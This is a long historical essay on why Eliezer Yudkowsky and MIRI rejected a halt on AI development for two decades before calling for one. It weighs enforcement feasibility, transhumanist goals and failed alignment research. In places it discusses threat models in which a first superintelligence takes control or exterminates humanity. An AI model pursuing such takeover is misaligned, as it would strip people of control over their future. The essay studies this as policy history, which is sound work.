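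He thought an actual ban would be worse because it would cripple academic discussion of Friendly AI, drive all projects out of public view, and give the lead to countries or factions that ignored the law and were less likely to care about safety.

He also didn't trust campaigners to notice that this was happening. He wrote that people who hear of a threat run the other way "even if it kills them", when a small change of course would be safer. They also feel a strong need to do something, and demanding relinquishment satisfies both impulses. People in this state don't plan for the possibility that AI arrives anyway. He offered no evidence for this account of his opponents, but it isn't needed for his practical point that anyone who campaigns for a ban ought to have some idea of what happens if the ban fails.

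Yudkowsky's alternative was selective support for Friendly AI projects. A donor or programmer who helps such a project makes some difference immediately, however few others join in, whereas a campaign for a ban achieves nothing until it has enough political power to pass one. He named supporting the Singularity Institute as one way to help, so he had an interest in the conclusion.

He rejected regulation too, because he thought legislators would require the wrong things. The proposals he had heard all involved some "unbreakable" feature like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He argued that even a legislature with the right theory could not enforce it, just as it could not force programmers to write modular code, which is divided into self-contained parts. Programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular.

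In 2003 Bill Hibbard, a critic of the institute, challenged Yudkowsky on this. Hibbard argued that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by corporations and governments, not on researchers' $5,000 desktops. He thought only a public movement and a regulatory agency could make such owners serve everyone's interests. Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason was that with enough computing power, people might produce an AI without understanding what they were doing. He still saw no use for rules, saying he could not write any guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written them themselves.

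This is a good objection to licensing AI but a weak one to a halt. An inspector must understand an AI's goals to certify that it is Friendly, but only has to find the computer and turn it off to enforce a halt. Hibbard and Yudkowsky agreed that the largest computers, which are also the easiest to find, posed the worst danger, but neither considered shutting them down. Yudkowsky's reason may have been that he expected smaller machines to catch up.

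### Whether slowing AI would have been a mistake anyway

These arguments are about whether a ban would work. In the same chapter, Yudkowsky argued that people should not slow AI down even if they could.

One reason was nanotechnology, which he expected to be a separate existential risk. He thought a Friendly AI could help people survive nanotechnology, for example by working on defences while refusing to design weapons, but that nanotechnology would do much less to help people survive AI. He therefore wanted AI to come first, whichever of the two was more dangerous in itself. If people delayed AI, they might have to face nanotechnology without its help, and they would still have to face AI later.

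His other reason also concerned cheap computing. Faster chips make it easier to build an AI, but he thought they wouldn't help make it Friendly, because that depends on understanding. He reckoned that with the computing power of 2001, creating an AI took more genius than making it Friendly, so anyone who could create one could probably make it Friendly too. That margin would shrink with each year of delay. Eventually developers could breed AIs by directed evolution, a kind of automated trial and error. Making them Friendly would then be the slowest part of the work, and a project that skipped it would win the race. He guessed that humanity might survive if ten leading projects were competing under those conditions, but not if there were a hundred. He concluded that the best time to create a Friendly AI was shortly after computers became powerful enough for any AI at all.

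Only the claim that a ban would fail is about feasibility. If someone had proved to Yudkowsky in 2001 that governments could stop all AI research for thirty years, he would have had to withdraw his reply to Joy. But he could still have opposed the ban, because chips would keep improving and nanotechnology might arrive in the meantime. Impossibility was therefore not his only reason, and he might have refused without it.

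But the two claims are connected, because much of Yudkowsky's case that delay was harmful rested on a judgment of feasibility. Faster chips are an argument against a halt only if the halt does not restrict them. Yudkowsky assumed it would not, because he thought nobody could stop progress in computing. The halt he proposed in TIME includes a cap on computing power, so it largely avoids this objection. The objection about nanotechnology would remain unless governments could stop nanotechnology too.

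Yudkowsky's case against delay also doesn't support the view that transhumanist goals ruled out a halt. He was comparing one risk of extinction with another, so someone who wanted only to prevent human extinction, and had no wish to live for centuries, could accept every step of his argument.

### "Just hold the horses"

Joy wanted relinquishment, so Yudkowsky's reply to him leaves some doubt about how he would have answered a more moderate proposal. An April 2001 exchange on Extropians, a mailing list for transhumanists, removes most of that doubt. Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, thought that creating an AI was a terrible idea if there was any appreciable chance of disaster, but he did not insist on giving it up permanently. "Relinquishment, shmerlinquishment," he wrote, "just hold the horses until we're ready." He asked whether that was too much to ask. His proposal was close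 to what is now called a halt.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, replied that it was, unless Leitl could explain why slowing down reduces the risk in as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it increases the risk. Suppose, he argued, that going ahead carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, and that trying to avoid the risk entirely has a 1% chance of success. If the attempt fails, the risk rises to 60%, because rogue factions will develop the technology in secret. The attempt then carries an overall risk of 0.99 × 60%, or about 59%, nearly three times the risk of going ahead. Yudkowsky thought Joy preferred the attempt only because he treated a 20% risk and a 60% risk as equally intolerable.

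Yudkowsky was not offering these figures as estimates, but his reasoning applies to other figures too. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt at a halt succeeds, *F* the risk of catastrophe if it fails, and *G* the risk of going ahead. If success removes the risk entirely, as he assumed, then the attempt is safer when

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *G*, that is, when *p* > 1 − *G*/*F*.

With his numbers, a halt would need more than a two-thirds chance of success, so someone could think it had an even chance and still refuse to ask for one. But if the risk of going ahead were 57% instead of 20%, a 5% chance of success would be enough.

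Yudkowsky could therefore have reversed his policy because he came to think that a halt was more likely to succeed, that a failed attempt was less harmful, or that the risk of going ahead was much greater, as someone who had lost hope in alignment would. The reversal alone doesn't show which. In the message he gave a halt almost no chance, which fits the view that he refused because it looked impossible. But by the same arithmetic, he would have refused even if he had given it a 60% chance.

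He left out what would be lost through delay, which could enter the calculation as *c*, the share of the good future's value lost by waiting even if the halt succeeds. In these terms, transhumanist goals would rule out a halt if *c* were larger than *G*, because an attempt would then never be worthwhile, however likely it was to succeed. Yudkowsky was writing to other transhumanists, who would have understood an appeal to the people who die while everyone waits, but the only loss he counted was catastrophe. He evidently thought the argument from risk was enough to answer Leitl, though he may have had other reasons that he didn't mention.

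### Strategies that need everyone

Yudkowsky later turned his reply to Joy into a general rule. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume. In that chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he classified ways of reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate:

- A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because a few defectors can ruin it.
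- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large existing group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the countries in the United Nations.
- A local strategy needs only enough determination, talent and money in one place to complete a particular task.

He considered unanimous strategies unworkable, though he noted that people propose them anyway. Majoritarian strategies sometimes work, but they take decades, enormous effort and some luck. He advised readers not to begin one unless they were willing to devote their lives to it, and added that one life would not be enough. He usually preferred local strategies, writing that raising $100 million is hard but far easier than bringing about global political change.

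People living beside a dry forest could try to protect their village from fire in three ways. They could ask everyone who enters the forest not to light a fire, but one careless camper could still start one. They could persuade the council to pay for clearing the undergrowth, which would take a majority and perhaps several years. Or half a dozen of them could borrow a digger and cut a firebreak, which would protect the village whatever the campers did.

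Yudkowsky thought it likely that the first AI to reach some critical level, such as the ability to keep improving itself, would pull so far ahead of its rivals that it determined the outcome for everyone. If that AI was Friendly, it could stop later ones from doing harm. Only one team would have to succeed, but it would have to do so on its first attempt and before anyone less careful reached that level. He admitted that this was extremely difficult, but the team would not need the rest of the world's permission.

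A halt looked hopeless by comparison. Yudkowsky concluded that speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy, and halting one requires an impossible unanimous strategy. He thought even very good compliance would not be enough. A calculation that he did not give himself shows why. Suppose a hundred groups can build a dangerous AI, and each has a 99% chance of obeying a ban in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 37% for one year and about one in 23,000 for ten years.

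By this classification, the halt Yudkowsky proposed in TIME is a majoritarian strategy, since the countries that signed would enforce it on the rest, by airstrike if necessary. A defector could ruin the plan only by escaping detection or by being too strong to attack. The plan directly addresses his 2008 objection, as one would expect if he had refused to seek a halt because he saw no workable way to do it.

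But he could have thought of this form of halt earlier. His precedent for the airstrikes, Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, was already twenty years old when he replied to Joy. Perhaps he didn't consider such a halt because he expected AI to need no facility that bombers could find. He may also have had little reason to look for a workable halt while he preferred a local strategy.

The 2008 chapter offers stronger evidence that feasibility decided the matter. Yudkowsky explained that he had considered both human enhancement and AI at the start of his career, and chose AI mainly because he did not expect powerful enhancement to arrive in time to make much difference. He feared that biology would be slow to work with and that regulators might not approve experiments on people. He was not confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement, and wrote that he might change jobs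 if someone found an enhancement method that was easier, safer and powerful enough.

He would not, however, stop working on Friendly AI in the hope that enhanced people would later do it better. He argued that waiting could be fatal if AI turned out to be easier than enhancement. Today he wants enhancement first and then alignment, with a halt to provide the time. In 2008 he would already have been pleased to see enhanced people build the first Friendly AI. He opposed waiting for them because he believed others would build an AI first, and a halt is meant to prevent that.

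The institute later put its doubts about a ban more mildly. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce, because AI promised great benefits and would give a competitive advantage to whoever had it. They also listed international cooperation on AI as a subject that deserved research. The change from "impossible" to "hard" may be due to the co-authors. The paper also uses AI's benefits to argue from both values and feasibility. It first responds to Joy that a well-designed AI could help to eradicate disease and make lives richer, which is a reason to want AI. It then cites those benefits as a reason countries would break a treaty.

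People could reach the same judgment without any transhumanist hopes. A participant in the online discussion *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes a footnote by the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed these risks with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, since that would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. The conversation was informal, and they were predicting what their own government would do, not whether a treaty could work. But their reasoning is close to Yudkowsky's reply to Joy, and they had no obvious wish to see superintelligence arrive soon.

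### The case for slower growth

By June 2013, Yudkowsky did not dislike every kind of delay. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* ("FAI" is Friendly AI), Yudkowsky (2013) asked LessWrong readers whether a slow world economy might be good news. If he had refused a halt because he couldn't bear to wait, he should have disliked delay from any cause.

The idea went against what he had grown up believing, that economic growth was a large part, perhaps most, of what had made life better since the Middle Ages. He still thought growth would be good in a future of steady technological progress, but he expected the outcome to depend on a race between Friendly and unfriendly AI. He argued that Friendly AI depends largely on insights that must come one after another, so adding researchers can't speed it up very much. People building unfriendly AI can divide the work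 among many people and use computing power to make up for what they don't understand. Growth provides more people and computers, so it helps unfriendly AI more. He wrote that he wished he had "more time, not less", and that he would rather unfriendly AI were due in 2055 than in 2035.

Wei Dai agreed in the comments and gave an example. Suppose that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while Friendly AI takes 2,000 and gets 1 a year. In an economy that doesn't grow, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If the economy and both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35. In both cases, Friendly AI has a twentieth of its work done by then. Slower growth doesn't make Friendly AI finish first in this example, but it gives people 65 more years to change the odds. Yudkowsky added that such a change would probably come from the movement of rationalists and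 effective altruists, which was growing faster than the economy.

Another commenter asked, mockingly, whether dumber politicians would help too. Yudkowsky answered seriously that they would, if they cut science funding and made no other relevant decision worse. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected that the argument relied on a long list of claims whose joint probability he put below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that almost any event looks improbable if someone breaks one path to it into enough steps and ignores the other paths. Whichever of them was right, Yudkowsky plainly believed that a twenty-year delay could be good.

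He did not propose to bring it about. In a note added to the post, he explained that deliberately trying to slow the world economy would probably have a very small effect, and that many ways of trying would be risky. He asked instead whether a good person should pass up chances to speed growth. He was somewhat reluctant to publish his own ideas for doing so, such as a national network of robotic electric cars, because they might work. He welcomed delay but saw no good way to cause it, as the feasibility view predicts.

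The post is consistent with most of what he wrote in 2001. He warned then against slowing AI while chips and nanotechnology raced ahead, but a weak economy slows all three. His emphasis had changed, though. In 2001 he argued that delaying work on Friendly AI would not make it any easier, and he cited nanotechnology as a reason to hurry. In 2013 he didn't mention nanotechnology, and he valued extra years because researchers could use them.

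Dislike of waiting therefore probably does not explain why he didn't seek a halt in the decade before 2023. The post is much weaker evidence about 2001, when he was in his early twenties and had recently advocated the fastest possible progress. He could have come to accept delay at any time in the twelve years between 2001 and the post. He also wanted the extra time for research on Friendly AI, so the post fits equally well with the explanation that he thought a halt was unnecessary as long as that research might succeed.

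## The view that transhumanist goals ruled a halt out

Yudkowsky wished for more time in 2013, but impatience could still explain why he rejected a halt in 2001. He had spent years before that calling for the fastest possible progress, and he thought superintelligence could end disease, aging and death. On the view that transhumanist goals ruled out a halt, people who expect that much from a technology will not agree to hold it back, and Yudkowsky's arguments about enforcement were secondary.

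Such hopes are an obvious reason to reject relinquishment, but not to reject a temporary halt. In April 2001 Leitl proposed a delay, after which he and his fellow transhumanists could still have the future they wanted, and Yudkowsky rejected that too. If Yudkowsky's goals were the reason, it was because he objected to waiting.

### Speed as the founding aim

MIRI acknowledges that speed was its founding aim, and Yudkowsky had wanted speed for years before he had an institute. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996), then seventeen, told a mailing list that he had published an essay, "Staring into the Singularity", to drive home how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. He also offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

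"Interim" presumably meant until a smarter mind could work out the real one. If people can't understand what such a mind would understand, they may be wrong about what life is for, so it makes sense to create something that can find out. This reason for speed has nothing to do with death. Two years later, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky looked forward to the morning when a programmer compiles the last line of code and sees the "Final Dawn".

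Yudkowsky also argued that progress would be very quick once AI arrived. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied the argument from Yudkowsky's website. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs as capable as people take over the research. After two years their speed doubles, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the following two years' work in six months, and so on. The intervals (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, at which point the speed is, in theory, infinite. Yudkowsky calculated that computers would match the human brain in 2021, and added, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

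On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky published a plan to reach the Singularity by building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and redesigns itself, with each improvement making it better at finding the next. He announced the plan in *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000) with a target date of 2010, and wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) that 2005 would be better. Volunteers would write the core of the program as open-source software. Companies would then pay for its growth because it would make programming cheaper, and the planned Singularity Institute would fund the first prototype and the final project. Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the institute that July, but he soon considered much of the plan obsolete because he now thought a small private team might do the whole job.

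Yudkowsky thought a complete and enforceable American ban on AI research was unlikely unless the Singularity became a major public issue. But he wanted supporters to be ready to fight any attempt to regulate AI, and to evade the rules if they passed. He thought some laws, which he preferred not to describe, might force the project to move to Australia or even China. He had already given up the idea of running the final program on computers all over the Internet, largely because it would have attracted regulators and protesters.

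Plans like these are good evidence for the values view, because a person who only thinks a ban won't work has no need to plan how to evade one. The evidence is weaker than it would be if Yudkowsky had wanted speed only for its benefits, because he got his dates from his fear that nanotechnology would wipe out the human race first. He allowed that both technologies might develop more slowly, but wrote that nobody could count on having until 2020. To someone who believed this, holding AI back put everyone's life at risk, so evading a ban could seem like a duty even if they had no interest in stopping aging.

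### 150,000 deaths a day

Yudkowsky (2000) gave his personal reasons in *The Singularitarian Principles*, the creed he published with the plan. It defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to that end. He hoped such intelligence would bring everyone endless life and growth. He wrote that about 150,000 people die every day and that most of the survivors live in quiet desperation. He said he could look any cancer patient or abused child in the eye because he was working to stop all of it permanently, and that this was how he had got into the subject.

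He then asked what the point would be "even if it were possible to delay the issue until a later generation". Of his sentences from these years, this one best supports the values view, because he supposes that a delay is possible and still rejects it.

He gave three reasons:

- Delay would leave humanity with the same options, since sooner or later somebody would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence.
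- Many people now alive would die of old age in the meantime. All four of his grandparents were living, and he wanted them to stay that way.
- The coercion that a long delay requires would drive the key technologies into secrecy, probably in the hands of rogue states or terrorists.

The argument from old age is a judgment about how bad a delay would be, and someone who cared less about people now alive would not find it persuasive. The other two arguments are claims about the effects of a delay. Yudkowsky has since changed his mind about the first of those two, because he now thinks a halt would give people time to enhance human intelligence and so leave them with better options.

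A rough calculation shows how much the argument from old age could justify. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die each year, or 0.9% of the six billion or so alive in 2001. Suppose that only those people count and that a safe superintelligence would end death. In his reply to Leitl, Yudkowsky used 20% as an illustrative risk of going ahead. About as many of these people would die during a twenty-two-year halt as would be expected to die from a 20% chance of losing everybody, so a longer halt would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed. In the notation used earlier for that reply, *c* would be larger than *G*.

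But this result depends heavily on who counts and how large the risk is. If people who might live in later ages count too, the deaths during a twenty-two-year wait are a tiny share of the total and hardly affect the decision. And if going ahead would almost certainly kill everyone, as MIRI's leaders now believe, someone who counts only the living should still accept a thirty-year halt, during which at most about 27% of them would die. Someone could therefore go from rejecting a halt to demanding one because they now think AI is much more dangerous, without caring any less about the people who would die during the wait.

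Yudkowsky didn't do this sum, and old age wasn't his main argument. He first stated that humanity's best chance of survival lay in creating the Singularity as fast as possible, and brought in the deaths afterwards. Still, the passage changes how his answer to Leitl should be read. He counted only the risk of catastrophe in that message, but he evidently still stood by the argument from old age, because it appears in the version of the *Principles* he revised the same month, on 19 April 2001. He may have written it in 2000 or added it in that revision.

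### The charge that both sides want the same utopia

Some critics of the AI industry think such hopes explain far more than one man's early opinions. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped the movements that hold them under the name TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that the very long-run future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share many ideas and members, that their outlook has roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that their dream of utopia drives the race to build general AI. They want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead, because engineers can test those for safety.

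On this account, people who race to build superintelligence and people who warn that it will kill everyone disagree only about how to reach the same utopia. A halt that is supposed to end in superintelligence doesn't change that aim. Yudkowsky and Soares also want enhanced humans to do the work that would end the halt, which gives anyone worried about eugenics another reason to object. Critics who hold this view would probably think Yudkowsky's reversal changed only the timing.

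A supporter of a strict ban made a similar complaint from inside effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. In January 2024 H.F., a contributor to the movement's online forum, asked why people couldn't simply accept the human condition. H.F. described a future of ten thousand years or more in which nobody builds general AI or uploads a mind, medicine extends life only modestly, and everyone dies within about a century of birth. Most effective altruists H.F. had talked to considered this a poor outcome. H.F. pointed out that even Yudkowsky would not say that people should never develop general AI.

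These critics are right that the aim has survived, as MIRI itself says. The aim explains why Yudkowsky rejected relinquishment in 2001 and why MIRI would still regard a permanent stop as a tragedy. But because the aim stayed the same, it can't by itself explain why he first refused a halt and later demanded one. It also doesn't explain why he and Leitl disagreed about whether to wait, since both were transhumanists. To explain that, the critics would need to show that Yudkowsky was less willing to wait than Leitl, or had different beliefs about what waiting would do.

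H.F.'s later change of mind counts slightly against them. H.F. had asked readers to put aside whether anyone could stop AI and to discuss the philosophy. By 15 January, after talking it over with them and others, H.F. had added a note that a permanent stop no longer seemed realistic and that even a long pause might not be feasible. H.F. did not want to live for ever and would have been glad to see AI stopped, but still came to doubt that anyone could stop it.

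### Why he would not ban nanotechnology

Yudkowsky opposed banning nanotechnology, or even regulating it, and explained why in the *Principles*. He held this position even though he expected nanotechnology to lead inevitably to a planetwide and very short war, and a ban would have removed the deadline he was racing against. If he refused to restrain AI because he longed for what it would bring, he should have been more willing to restrain a technology he dreaded.

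His practical reason, which he also gave for AI, was that a ban would hand the technology to rogue states or terrorists. He compared this to the Second World War, when refusing to develop nuclear weapons could have let Hitler win. He favoured stopping the *proliferation* of dangerous technologies, including nuclear weapons, and objected only to suppressing their development.

He also thought that a fight over nanotechnology would ruin the transhumanist movement. For every person who loved one technology and feared another, there was probably someone who felt the opposite, and some people thought that nanotechnology was the key to the future and that AI would exterminate humanity. If each camp tried to get the other's technology banned, both would lose, and people with less foresight would decide the outcome. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by attacking whether or not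 the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked.

Another reason was humility. He couldn't be sure that he understood the future better than the people working on nanotechnology, and their research might turn out to be necessary for the computers that AI needed. He compared suppressing technologies to steering a car by shooting out its tires.

Someone with no great hopes for AI could accept all of these reasons except the last. He feared that a Congress persuaded to regulate nanotechnology would go on to regulate AI, brain-computer interfaces and everything else that transhumanists wanted. His tolerance of nanotechnology shows that he had several objections to suppressing technology that had nothing to do with his hopes for AI. It doesn't prove that those hopes were irrelevant, because he was protecting nanotechnology partly to protect AI.

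Yudkowsky's early values included political ones as well as the wish for a transhuman future. He traced his movement back through transhumanist anarcho-capitalism (the belief that markets can do without a state) to libertarian science fiction. He wrote that transhumanists of every kind despised Luddites, who he said would still have penicillin in trials at the Food and Drug Administration if they had their way. When he announced *The Plan to Singularity*, his email signature included the words "Voting for Libertarians". He admitted that an intellectual heritage isn't an argument. But when he wrote the *Principles*, he would have needed a great deal of persuading to ask any government for the controls in the TIME article, even apart from his views on death.

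### The belief that a smarter mind would be a better one

Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the institute on the assumption that greater intelligence guarantees greater morality, which the values view also has to account for. If that were true, there would be nothing to fear and no reason for a halt. Even someone with no interest in living longer, who only wanted good done in the world, would want the wisest possible mind to arrive soon. MIRI now says that Yudkowsky was "completely wrong" about this. To the extent that the mistake caused the founders' hurry, the hurry is weak evidence about their values. Yudkowsky became more cautious, as someone would who corrected the mistake but kept the same hopes.

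But this mistake was unusual because it concerned how people should decide what is good. Evidence eventually corrects a wrong forecast of how fast chips will improve, but it doesn't correct a view like this in the same way. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky called intelligence the essence of morality. He argued that almost everyone in the past, including his earlier selves, would have got the deepest questions wrong because nobody had yet thought of the necessary arguments. He believed he had at least as many fundamental arguments left to discover as he had already found. It seemed to follow that people should trust a greater intelligence to choose better than they could.

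He wrote that superintelligences might have no use for humanity and break people up for their atoms. In that case, he thought, perhaps they would be right, and humans who became intelligent enough to understand the issues would agree. He refused to hope for any paradise that went against the ultimate good.

He even considered the case in which people knew for certain that any superintelligence would exterminate them. He called this the "Shiva-Singularity" and thought all humanity might still share it as a goal, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He found this prospect much less attractive than endless life for everyone.

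MIRI would probably not publish this today. Yudkowsky once accepted human extinction, but only if whatever replaced humanity was *better*, so his fight against extinction now does not show that his values changed. MIRI fears a superintelligence that kills everyone in pursuit of something worthless. The younger Yudkowsky would not have wanted that either, but he thought it unlikely.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky defined failure as any event that sterilizes the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System, because that would prevent the Singularity for good. He added that most people in the movement wanted to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, so billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure. If a superintelligence counts as intelligent life, one that killed every human being would not meet his definition of complete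 failure. With this definition, he could tolerate a much larger risk to humanity than he could when he wrote the TIME article. Part of the difference comes from his faith in intelligence, but part of it seems to be that human survival mattered less to him then.

### When he changed his mind

MIRI dates its turn to alignment to about 2003, but that seems too late, because Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* already discussed in 2001 whether an AI would be benevolent or hostile. If he already feared hostile AI in 2001, the belief that intelligence brings morality can't explain his refusal that year. If he held that belief until 2003, it is odd that he had already written at length about making an AI friendly.

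Yudkowsky seems to have given up the belief in stages. In the revised *Principles* of April 2001, he wrote that he had once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", a claim he now marked "(probably true)". He had also been sure that a superintelligence's ethics would look like kindness and love to human beings, which he now marked "(unknown)". He said the invention of Friendly AI had made things a bit more complicated. So when he refused Leitl, he still thought a superintelligence would probably be ethical, but he no longer relied on it to be kind.

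Yudkowsky gave up the rest in late 2002 and described the experience in a series of posts in 2008. In one of them, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled realizing that he had carefully avoided updating his plans for six years. Six years earlier, in 1996, he had published "Staring into the Singularity". He knew he had to stop and say that he wasn't ready and didn't yet know how to build an AI. He had understood that even if you did everything you were supposed to do, "Nature was still allowed to kill you." Afterwards he regarded everything he had written in 2002 or earlier as obsolete. MIRI gives a date of about 2003, which is when the institute's work came to reflect his change of mind.

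Another post in the series, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, helps to explain it. Yudkowsky had noticed that human intelligence, natural selection and a device he had invented for a story all squeeze the future into a narrow region of what is possible. He called anything that does so an optimization process. Natural selection has produced eyes and wings without caring about anyone, so a process can be very good at reaching a result without the result being good. Once he thought of intelligence this way, he had little reason to expect a more powerful mind to have better aims.

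None of this required Yudkowsky to give up the hope of ending death, and nothing in these posts suggests that he did, but he did change his attitude to speed. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so someone else would probably win if Yudkowsky insisted on solving friendliness first. Yudkowsky answered that other AI researchers were always saying that anyone who delayed would lose the prize, and that they went ahead without understanding even the basic problems. He wrote that a researcher had to put his rivals and "the ticking clock" completely out of his mind to see what the problem demanded.

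A man who could not bear 150,000 deaths a day would find that advice very hard to follow. By 2008 at the latest, Yudkowsky was prepared to let his own project take as long as it needed, even if it risked coming second. But he wasn't asking anyone else to stop. As Legg's objection shows, this meant that one cautious group had slowed down while all the others carried on, which is close to the effect Yudkowsky had warned in 2001 that a ban would have.

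Even at the time of the change, he still seems to have been hurrying because computing was getting cheaper. On 9 December 2002, in a message that a reader quoted in the same discussion, he wrote that he would happily give his ideas for human enhancement to any organization with at least $100 million a year to spend on it and a way around the legal problems with the FDA. Nobody was offering the money, he said, and in the meantime "Moore's Law goes on ticking." He was referring to the steady doubling of transistors on chips, on which his 2001 argument had relied, and he didn't mention the people who were growing old.

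### Which years it explains

Yudkowsky's transhumanist goals explain his refusal to support a halt from 1996 to 2000 better than any doubt about governments could. He wanted the Singularity as soon as possible, planned to resist anyone who tried to slow it down, and said he took up the work to end death and suffering. His faith in greater intelligence also contributed, because without it he would have had to ask whether speed was safe.

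In 2001, Yudkowsky's goals and his view of the risks both gave him reason to refuse a halt. He had written that a delay would be pointless even if it were possible, partly because people would die waiting, and he hadn't withdrawn this when he answered Leitl. So his goals could have been enough to make him refuse a long halt. But he also believed that delay would make extinction more likely. While he believed that, he never had to choose between his grandparents and the survival of humanity, and it is impossible to say which he would have put first. Leitl came closest to making him choose, and Yudkowsky replied that waiting would be more dangerous.

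The explanation is much weaker after 2002. Yudkowsky had lost his faith that a superintelligence would be good, by 2008 he was telling researchers to ignore time pressure, and in 2013 he wished for more time. He kept his transhumanist hopes throughout and still held them when he called for a halt, so they can't be what kept him from calling for one earlier. For most of those years he was counting on Friendly AI, rather than a halt, to prevent a catastrophe.

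## The view that failed alignment research changed the choice

For two decades Yudkowsky and his institute planned to survive superintelligence by working out how to make it safe, a plan that did not need any government's help. While they thought this might succeed, they had little reason to ask for a halt that they expected to fail. On this view, losing hope in that research was enough to change their minds, even if a halt seemed no more achievable and they objected to delay as much as before.

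Some of Yudkowsky's remarks fit this view well. In TIME, he described a halt as a last resort, and he later told a LessWrong reader that there was nothing else left. People say such things when their other options have failed, whether or not the remaining one looks any better than before.

### Building a Friendly AI

In 2013 Yudkowsky still talked about MIRI, or a group much like it, building the first Friendly AI. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, was less confident that this was wise, and explained why in a note to MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013). When the two revised the bylaws early that year, they compromised. MIRI would do research, raise awareness and advise others, and would build a smarter-than-human AI itself only "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped this would never be necessary. He admitted that few people gave a nonprofit much chance of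 building the first AI. But he worried that powerful people would ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, when it would be very hard to finish the mathematics of Friendly AI in time.

Muehlhauser also called superintelligence "probably inevitable" and thought the thing most likely to prevent it was a global catastrophe that stopped scientific progress first. He listed work that might do more good than Friendly AI research, such as better technological forecasting and the spread of effective altruism. The list did not include a campaign to stop AI, which fits his view that nothing short of a catastrophe was likely to stop it.

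Later that year Yudkowsky defended the plan to three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Yudkowsky told them that civilization wasn't dealing with the problem and that he didn't expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of handing a reckless AI project, thirty years later, results that would make its system safe. He said the first Friendly AI didn't have to come from "MIRI's basement", but it had to come from people who had been careful from the start, and he saw no AI project that was anywhere near careful enough.

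Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for a small team that Yudkowsky had trained himself. He wanted MIRI to turn it into a large academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky answered that he would like this better if he could picture a world where everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an unfriendly one five years earlier. He estimated that 90% of the work on a Friendly AI was building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard, and Muehlhauser pointed out that other people could use that knowledge to build an AI that wasn't Friendly. Nobody in the room mentioned that an enforced halt would have removed this difficulty, because researchers could then have published their results without anyone being free to misuse them.

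They touched on stopping AI twice. Yudkowsky had said that an AI with no goals of its own, which would only answer questions, might take fifty years longer to develop than a Friendly one. Muehlhauser remarked that many approaches would be open to them if they could convince the whole world to stop building AI and then do it in the "safest, slowest way possible". Amodei observed that Yudkowsky apparently didn't think the problem was too hard for people with a hundred years to work on it. Yudkowsky said he usually thought in terms of two hundred, and that there were very few things people couldn't do in that time. They then joked about a superintelligence that doesn't believe in the number 17, and nobody asked how the world might be persuaded to stop.

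In 2013 Yudkowsky thought researchers lacked time more than ability. He has since guessed that unenhanced researchers would fail even if they had a century, which suggests he has become more pessimistic about their ability too.

Near the end, Karnofsky returned to the subject, saying that people had sometimes agreed that a technology was dangerous and that nobody should do certain things with it until everyone was ready, often with a government taking control. Yudkowsky didn't dispute the history, but he doubted it would happen again. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard had warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons through a letter from Albert Einstein, and Yudkowsky thought no president would act on such a letter now. He ranked dangers from easiest to hardest for officials to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and Friendly AI. He thought the limit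 of their understanding lay somewhere between viruses and nanotechnology.

Karnofsky strongly disagreed, because he thought powerful people would listen once someone told them a technology mattered for national security. Amodei said he believed DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had once declined to fund some synthetic biology on safety grounds.

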